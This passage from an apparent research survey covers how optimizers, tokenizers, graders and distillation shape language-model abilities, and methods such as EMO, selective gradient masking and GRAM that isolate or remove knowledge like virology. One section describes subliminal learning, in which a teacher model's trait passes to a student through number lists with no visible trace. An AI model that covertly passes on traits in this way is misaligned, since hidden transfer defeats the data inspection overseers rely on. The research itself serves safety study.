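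This experiment comes closest to showing that an optimizer can determine whether a model has an ability at all, since the two models saw the same kinds of sequence. It also shows that separate parts aren't always desirable. A network that learns each step separately can do less, yet may look more modular in a damage matrix, than one that learns a general rule for stepping around the circle.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared GPT-2 models of 124 and 354 million parameters trained on web text with either Muon or Adam. The Muon models were better at predicting text with typing errors. They were also better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, although the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model with Adam. In image models, Muon's features matched or beat those from Adam and gradient descent on four new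 classification tasks.

Ruan and colleagues trained their models further on each new task, while Dragutinović and colleagues tested theirs on unseen cases without further training. In the language tests, Ruan and colleagues compared Muon only with Adam, because gradient descent doesn't train language models well. They gave both optimizers the same amount of training, and Muon learns faster, so some of its advantage may come from a better-trained starting model and not from a different kind of feature.

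The two groups also interpret the number of directions in use differently. Ruan and colleagues measure it by effective rank, which would be 10 if activity varied equally along ten directions. It averaged 16.0 across the layers of GPT-2 when trained with Muon and 11.1 when trained with Adam, and they take the higher rank as a sign of richer features. Dragutinović and colleagues take a high rank as a sign of memorization, but their toy task needed only four dimensions. Web text needs far more, so extra directions could be useful for GPT-2 but wasteful in the toy task.

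Muon does better than Adam or its variant AdamW in some cases and worse in others. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models of 300 million parameters on the same web text and used a linear probe to read the last digit of a number from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85.4 for a transformer trained with Muon and 72.1 for one trained with AdamW. For Mamba-2, a different architecture, it scored 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that Muon does better than Adam at recognizing three-dimensional shapes but worse on one set of molecules. In these larger tests, models could do the tasks with either optimizer, but the choice of optimizer affected how well they did them.

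### The same picture from different networks

An optimizer could also change a network's internal organization without changing its behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies this in networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Every neuron has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display a neuron's entire behaviour as an image.

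Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and wiring of the networks that generated the chosen pictures. The researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

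The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides separately when one computation would do for both, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

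They considered whether the trained network was orderly in directions that cross neurons, as in the example of *g* + *a* and *g* − *a*. They still found disorder when they looked at the main directions of activity and when they changed the weights in random directions. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though these results don't rule out every other way of dividing the network.

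Apart from the use of evolution or gradient descent, the two networks differed in their history and wiring. People had guided the evolved network through a long series of other pictures, while the second network was trained only on the finished skull and had much denser wiring. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wiring. When the evolved network's sparse connections were kept but new weights were trained with Adam, some of the symmetry returned. The researchers also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining it each time. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make the features more orderly.

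Order also depended on depth. It peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and fell when the researchers added or removed a few. It disappeared when they trained one network to draw three pictures, which suggests that language models may lack it too, since they have to do many more tasks.

Do and colleagues scored order by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that passed this check. It measures how well the picture withstands such changes, which isn't quite the same as having separate parts, because a weight that does almost nothing would also pass.

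Kumar and colleagues also give an example from a larger model, GPT-3, released in 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They conclude that it counted different objects with different mechanisms. But a single shared mechanism could make the same mistake if the animal words disturbed it, and only an intervention inside the model could distinguish these explanations. The skull networks do establish that correct behaviour can't show whether a network is modular.

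### How a tokenizer changes arithmetic

A tokenizer can split 578 into three digits or keep it as one token. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A model that uses one token for the whole number picks from 1,000 possible answers in one step, and training gives it no credit for getting two of the three digits right. A model that uses digit tokens picks each digit from ten options, and training corrects each choice separately.

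In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, changing only how the numbers were split into tokens. They reversed the digits, so that the model wrote the units first and could carry as it went. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved models in each condition.

| Numbers in the question | Answer in digits | Answer as one token |
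| --- | --- | --- |
| Split into digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Whole | 98.6% | 85.3% |

All the models could add, but how well depended on the tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the form of the answer, because models with the same form of answer had similar learning curves. The accuracies support this less clearly. Changing only the form of the answer lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and changing only the form of the question lowered it by 1.4, while changing both lowered it by 14.7. Choosing the five best models may have hidden differences in how reliably each kind learned.

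The form of the answer clearly affected the models' activity. Just before a model began its answer, linear probes could recover only the units digit if the model wrote the answer as separate digits, but all three digits if it wrote the answer as a single token. The first kind of model seems to work out the digits one at a time, and the second all at once.

The tokenizer may affect how many modules a model has for addition. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found in *Modular Arithmetic* that larger language models have separate groups of feed-forward neurons for units, tens and hundreds. Intervening on a group changed the corresponding digit of the answer. That paper reports such groups with both kinds of tokenizer, but the 2026 paper describes its results as three circuits in models with whole-number tokens and one in models with digit tokens. Perhaps a model that writes one digit at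 a time can use the same circuit at each step.

Fu and colleagues also link tokenization to internal structure. When they trained transformers on sums of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three, probes could read the last digit of a number almost perfectly, whichever optimizer they used. When every number fitted in one token, the structure varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. But the single-token task also had only about 500,000 different sums, each repeated roughly 1,000 times in training, so tokenization may not be the only cause.

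Representing each number as a single token doesn't have to make arithmetic worse. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), small models that used a special single-token encoding did one-step calculations almost perfectly.

### What an automatic grader adds

The study of small search agents compared three graders for reinforcement learning while keeping the rest of the training the same. One rewarded only answers that exactly matched the correct one. Another gave partial credit for shared words, measured by

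F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's words that are correct and recall is the share of the correct words that it gives. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Curie", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. The last grader also rewarded the right format.

The exact-match grader gave the worst results in each of three runs, even when the researchers scored the models by exact matches. A likely reason is that the training method compares several answers to the same question. If all of them are wrong, an exact-match grader gives each one 0, and the model has nothing to learn from. Partial credit would still favour a partly correct answer like "Curie" over "Einstein". The study, which covers only one small model, proposes a similar explanation but doesn't establish it. The grader changed how well the model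 learned to answer with the search tool, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model could already have found the same answers before this training, given more attempts.

Researchers test for that with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 3%. Its pass@1 is 26.5%, and its pass@64 is about 93%, because 64 attempts will probably include a success on the harder problem. If reinforcement learning changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%, because the model solves the first problem more reliably but can no longer solve the second.

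*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test had only 30 problems, the drop is a single problem. The results are better evidence that training failed to extend the range of problems the model could solve than that training narrowed this range.

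*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two mathematics tests in which the trained model could solve only 0% to 1% of problems that the original model could not, with up to 1,024 attempts. It also cites work in which spurious rewards produced much of the usual gain. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so if that result holds, much of the mathematics must already have been in the model. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Longer training or different tasks might give another answer. Even if the ability was already there, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is of little practical use for that problem until training makes it reliable.

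### What a student takes from its teacher

Distillation can give a model an ability it didn't have. For example, Hassid and colleagues' untrained models learned mathematics from worked answers generated by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Those answers contained the mathematics, so the source of the ability was visible in the data.

A student can also pick up something that isn't visible in its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although cats never appeared in the training data. The student gained a tendency rather than an ability, since it could already write about cats.

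Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. Suppose both models start with the same two weights, and acquiring a preference raises the teacher's by 0.2 and 0.1. If the output on a list of numbers is the sum of the two weights, the teacher's output is 0.3 higher than the student's. Gradient descent closes the gap by raising each of the student's weights by 0.15. If the answer to a question about animals depends on the first weight, the student's answer changes too. In a student that started from different weights, the same adjustment might affect something unrelated.

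Later experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. It also finds that the effect doesn't require low-rank adapters such as LoRA, although the earlier paper's title suggests it does. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show both the teacher's trait and related traits.

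These results make it harder to trace an ability to its source. The student's fine-tuning data contains no text about cats, so someone trying to explain its preference for them would have to know which model wrote the numbers. But a preference for one animal takes very little information to pass on, so the experiments don't show that a student could learn medicine or programming from lists of numbers.

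## Models trained to keep abilities apart

The choice of optimizer or tokenizer can change how a model's parts divide the work, but developers rarely choose either for that reason. Four groups of researchers have changed training specifically to keep abilities in separate parts. Studies of ordinary models can't settle whether a capable model has to spread its abilities over shared parts or whether ordinary training just happens to produce that arrangement. If a model with separate parts performs as well as an ordinary one trained on the same data, the sharing wasn't necessary. Any shortfall shows how much performance is lost by keeping the abilities separate.

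### One pool of experts per document

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token to the experts it scores highest for that token, so a single page of text can use most of the model's experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. During training, the router averages its routing weights over the whole document, and the experts with the highest averages form the pool. The router then chooses each token's experts only from that pool.

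Take a layer with four experts that uses one per token, and a document of three tokens with a pool of two experts. The router gives these weights:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The third token would normally go to expert 4, but now it goes to expert 1. The router rescales its weights for experts 1 and 2 from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. If medical documents tend to get similar pools, the experts in those pools receive most of the medical training, and the router becomes more likely to choose them for the next medical document. The rule requires document boundaries but no labels marking text as medical.

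Lasy and colleagues had suggested that load balancing pushes related tokens apart, and Wang and colleagues ran into this problem. When they measured balance over a few documents at a time, the penalty for uneven use worked against the pool rule and training became unstable. Measuring it over many documents at once largely removed the conflict, because different documents can use different experts. A model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, when it had 32 experts available, but 33.6% with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a new pool size at random for every document.

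The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, uses one billion of them for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same data for comparison. To specialize either model in a subject such as physics or law, they kept only the experts in each layer with the highest average routing weight on sample questions. With 25% of the experts left, accuracy fell by an average of about 1 percentage point for EMO and about 10 for the ordinary model. With 12.5% left, it fell by about 3 points for EMO and about 15 for the ordinary model.

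The contrast is larger than it appears from these figures, because guessing scores 25% on MMLU and the full models scored only about 42%. Losing 15 points would leave the ordinary model barely better than guessing, while EMO still scored 39.9% with 16 experts. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the ordinary model when many remained, but its accuracy still fell sharply when few remained. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, EMO scored 12.0% with all its experts, 12.2% with 16 and 6.9% with eight. These models are weak by current standards, so the experiment can't show whether a few experts would also be enough for advanced mathematics.

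The pool rule had a small cost when the researchers used all the experts. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO did slightly worse than the other model on four of the five measures, and on the same four in a shorter run of 130 billion tokens. The difference is therefore probably real, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched.

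The rule also changed which tokens used the same experts. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the ordinary model's groups included prepositions, proper names and forms of "to be", while EMO's included health, US politics and film reviews. Across 24 categories of web page, the routing similarity between most pairs of categories was above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO. The difference was clearest in the later layers. In the early layers of both models, routing depended little on the subject.

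Much of this separation can be added late in training. The researchers took an ordinary model that had already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule for 50 billion more. The resulting model scored 42.3% on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8% with a quarter of them. That 3.5-point loss is larger than EMO's 1.4 but far smaller than that of the ordinary model trained without the rule. So about a twentieth of the original amount of training can reorganize an ordinary model a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its abilities had to be spread out.

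These tests show that a few experts are enough for a subject, though every subset also keeps the attention blocks and one expert that processes all tokens. Deleting those few experts might not remove the subject from the full model, because other experts might also store knowledge of it. Wang and colleagues propose switching off experts for biomedical knowledge or adult content, but they haven't tested this. On the mixed questions in MMLU's "other" category, subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch, and the researchers left this category out of their averages. They take this result as further evidence that each subset holds only particular subjects.

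### Reserving weights for text to be forgotten

Removal was the aim of Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few weights in every layer before training starts. In their largest model, these belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. If the aim is to remove biology, training treats text in one of three ways:

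| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that the optimizer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| No label | All | All |

Suppose a reserved weight is 0.50 with a gradient of 2, an ordinary weight is 0.30 with a gradient of 3, and the learning rate is 0.01. A passage labelled as biology changes the reserved weight to 0.48 and leaves the ordinary one at 0.30. The same passage without a label changes both weights, to 0.48 and 0.27. Text labelled as something else trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so the researchers can set those weights to zero at the end with little harm to other subjects.

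The method is a version of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. The original blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations. This also disturbed the gradients of other weights, and some ordinary weights could still learn from the text the model was supposed to forget. Shilov and colleagues instead run the full backward pass and then discard the gradients of the ordinary weights.

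Reserving weights makes labelling errors less harmful. If a data filter misses an article on biology, the model learns from it with all its weights. With gradient masking, the model already relies largely on the reserved weights to predict biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption. To test it, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the part to remove, then measured its gradients without masking. The reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. The ordinary weights received updates of about the same size from both, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why those weights learned so little Spanish.

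The weights that weren't reserved for Spanish learned very little of it. In one test, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144 million. The percentage that the remaining weights learned from fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

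The model with reserved weights was somewhat worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, it ended up predicting English only about as well as a model trained on filtered data did 80% of the way through its training. But at any given level of English, it was worse at Spanish than the filtered model. If the labels were perfect, filtering would be better, since it would remove the Spanish without making the English worse.

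The researchers then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article only one topic, so articles labelled medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. The model trained with gradient masking predicted biology worse than either filtered model. It predicted the neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It had evidently learned some medicine and chemistry from the articles on those subjects while keeping much of their biology out of the weights not reserved for it.

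General knowledge fell slightly, by about as much as cutting an ordinary model's training by 5% would lower it. Both filters improved general knowledge, because the training time they saved went to other text.

The removal was also fairly hard to undo. The model with reserved weights needed 350 steps of fine-tuning, or 92 million biology tokens, to predict biology as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with the strict filter also needed 350 steps, and the one trained with the weak filter needed 325. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested, needed only 50. Part of this resistance may come from the slightly weaker general ability of the model with reserved weights. In the later stages, it relearned biology at a similar rate to a less thoroughly trained weak-filter model matched for general knowledge.

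### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

A developer might want virologists to have a model that knows virology and everyone else to have one that doesn't. Filtering requires a separately trained model for each such combination of abilities. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get them all from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module for each restricted subject to every layer:

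output = core(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the input to the feed-forward block, and the core is a feed-forward block of normal size. *E*₁ might be the virology module and *E*₂ the cybersecurity module. Each *m* is 1 if the developer switches its module on and 0 if not. The core always runs, and there is no router.

During training, virology text passes through the core and the virology module together. It always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights in only some batches, about half of them in the main experiment. Selective gradient masking fully shields the shared weights from labelled text, while this method shields them only partly. Blocking these updates more often separates the subjects better but makes the model worse at the restricted ones. On general text, the researchers sometimes switched on a random module so that the core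 learned to work with or without one.

Roland and colleagues measure how much of an ability remains by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. A ratio of 0.4 means that the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary one did 40% of the way through training. Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for the abilities to keep and 0 for those to remove.

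Switching off a module can leave the ratio well above 0 when its subject is hard to tell apart from the rest. In a first test on children's stories, the researchers gave each of four topics its own module. With a topic's module on, the ratio for that topic averaged 0.95, close to the 0.96 from filtering. But with the module for deadline stories off and another topic's module on, the ratio for deadline stories was still 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. These stories consist mostly of the same simple English as the others, which the core learns anyway. Increasing the number of topics from four to 20 did not reduce the separation much.

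The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each subject. It came close to matching five separately filtered models, both in the abilities it kept and in those it lost, with about a fifth of their total training compute. The four modules together have about 197 million parameters, a quarter as many as the ordinary model, but a user who needs one subject runs only one module.

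The researchers also fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens of a removed subject. The model with its module switched off regained about as little ability as a filtered model, while a model treated with an unlearning method regained most of what it had lost. This was a mild attack, using only about 0.003% as much data as the original training. Maiwald and colleagues used far more data to restore the ability of filtered protein models, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack would partly succeed here too.

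A simpler method matched GRAM in the main experiment. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject. GRAM did better in two harder tests. In the first, the model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas combining all the adapters made the results worse. Four GRAM modules can therefore provide 16 combinations of abilities. In the second, only half of the training data had labels, and the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering, probably because GRAM's modules absorbed much of the unlabelled text.

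Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. They kept only virology among the special subjects. As the models grew, the ratio for the removed subjects fell, and fine-tuning on the same small sample restored less. Filtered models showed the same trend. The researchers suggest that a small model's success on nuclear physics comes mostly from general English, while a large model also learns the physics itself, which it can't get from other text.

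The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, so it can fall without larger models knowing less about the removed subjects. The largest ordinary model used thousands of times as much computing as the smallest, so a large model with a ratio of 0.2 could still predict nuclear physics better than a small one with a ratio of 0.5. The trend is also less certain at the largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind there. At 5 billion, GRAM's score for virology was above the trend. They attribute this to the training settings and don't regard it as a real advantage.

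### Experts modelled on brain networks

Languages and subjects differ in their vocabulary, which makes them relatively easy to separate. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried to divide models by kinds of thinking. They took pretrained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, including its attention block. A router in each layer sends each token to one copy. The researchers intended the copies to specialize in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. The first three correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks, and the fourth to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine events.

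To make the four identical experts differ, the researchers collected 3,055 problems with worked answers and had GPT-4o assign each part of an answer to one expert. They trained each expert on its own parts, then froze the experts and trained the router. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on 939,000 general examples without these labels. In the model they tracked through this last stage, the router kept sending the same kinds of text to the same experts, although the loss did not require this.

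In the two Llama models tested, removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. On two broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. Removing the language expert substantially lowered scores on nearly everything. This is a one-way dependence, like Model C's in the invented damage matrices. The router sends most tokens to the language expert in the early layers, whatever the subject, so the logic expert couldn't do mathematics by itself, even though it is selective for mathematics.

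The researchers also applied the brain-imaging tests that an earlier study had used on ordinary models. The arithmetic test mainly picked out units in the logic expert, as intended. The language test picked out more units in the language expert in early layers, but more in the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind test was less successful at picking out the social expert, possibly because it uses so few stories.

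To measure the cost, the researchers gave the same data to an ordinary model and to one with four copies of each layer but no assigned roles. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and MMLU:

| Model | GSM8K, 1 billion | GSM8K, 3 billion | MMLU, 1 billion | MMLU, 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 58.0 | 29.7 | 48.6 |
| Four copies, no roles | 30.5 | 51.6 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
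| Four copies with brain-like roles | 34.7 | 57.2 | 31.2 | 45.4 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues emphasize that copies with assigned roles mostly did better than copies without them. But at both sizes, the ordinary model scored higher than the specialized one on seven of the eight tests they report, even though the specialized model stores four versions of every layer. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Splitting the layers seems to have done some harm, and giving the copies distinct roles seems to have undone part of it.

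The separation also depended on the architecture. When the experts shared an attention block, as they do in most mixture-of-experts models, the same labels and training produced the intended roles in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3-billion-parameter one.

### What separation requires and what stays shared

The four methods differ in how much people have to tell the model and in what the separation cost.

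| Method | Information supplied | Parts that all text uses | Cost in general performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMO | Document boundaries | Attention, embeddings, one expert | Up to 1.9 points on four of five measures |
| Selective gradient masking | Labels for some of the text | All weights except the reserved ones | Equal to about 5% of training |
| GRAM | A subject label for each batch, or for half the data | Attention, embeddings, the core | Small |
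| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | Brain categories for 3,055 worked answers | Embeddings and, in practice, the early language expert | Lower on seven of eight tests, mostly by small margins |

Using document boundaries takes almost no extra work, but training then determines which subjects are grouped together. A developer worried about virology can't be sure that EMO will give it separate experts rather than group it with the rest of medicine. Labels let the developer choose how to divide the abilities, but they require sorting a large amount of text before training. The brain categories needed the fewest labels, but they reflect a theory about people that may not suit every ability of a model.

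These drawbacks are small enough to suggest that models don't have to spread knowledge of a subject as widely as ordinary training does. But all the evidence comes from fairly small models. With selective gradient masking and GRAM, researchers have only shown that models get worse at predicting text about a subject, and nobody has tested whether models that lose a module also fail at practical tasks in that subject. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later fine-tuning would blur the boundaries between their modules. The brain-inspired experts kept their roles through 939,000 examples, but none of those examples were meant to teach one expert another's job.

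Basic language is the clearest case of an ability that stays shared. Roland and colleagues also tried DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own feed-forward module and has no common core. It did badly when some subjects had little text, because each module had to learn ordinary English separately from its own subject's text. GRAM's core avoids this duplication, and EMO's always-active expert may do the same. When Wang and colleagues left that expert out of an early version, accuracy with all the experts in use fell from 33.6% to 31.9%.

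Neighbouring subjects, by contrast, share parts because they share facts. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. A module can hold the knowledge specific to virology, but doctors also need the general biology that virologists rely on, so it belongs in the core. Switching off the virology module leaves that biology in place. If it were in the module instead, switching the module off would also take it away from doctors. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap this much.
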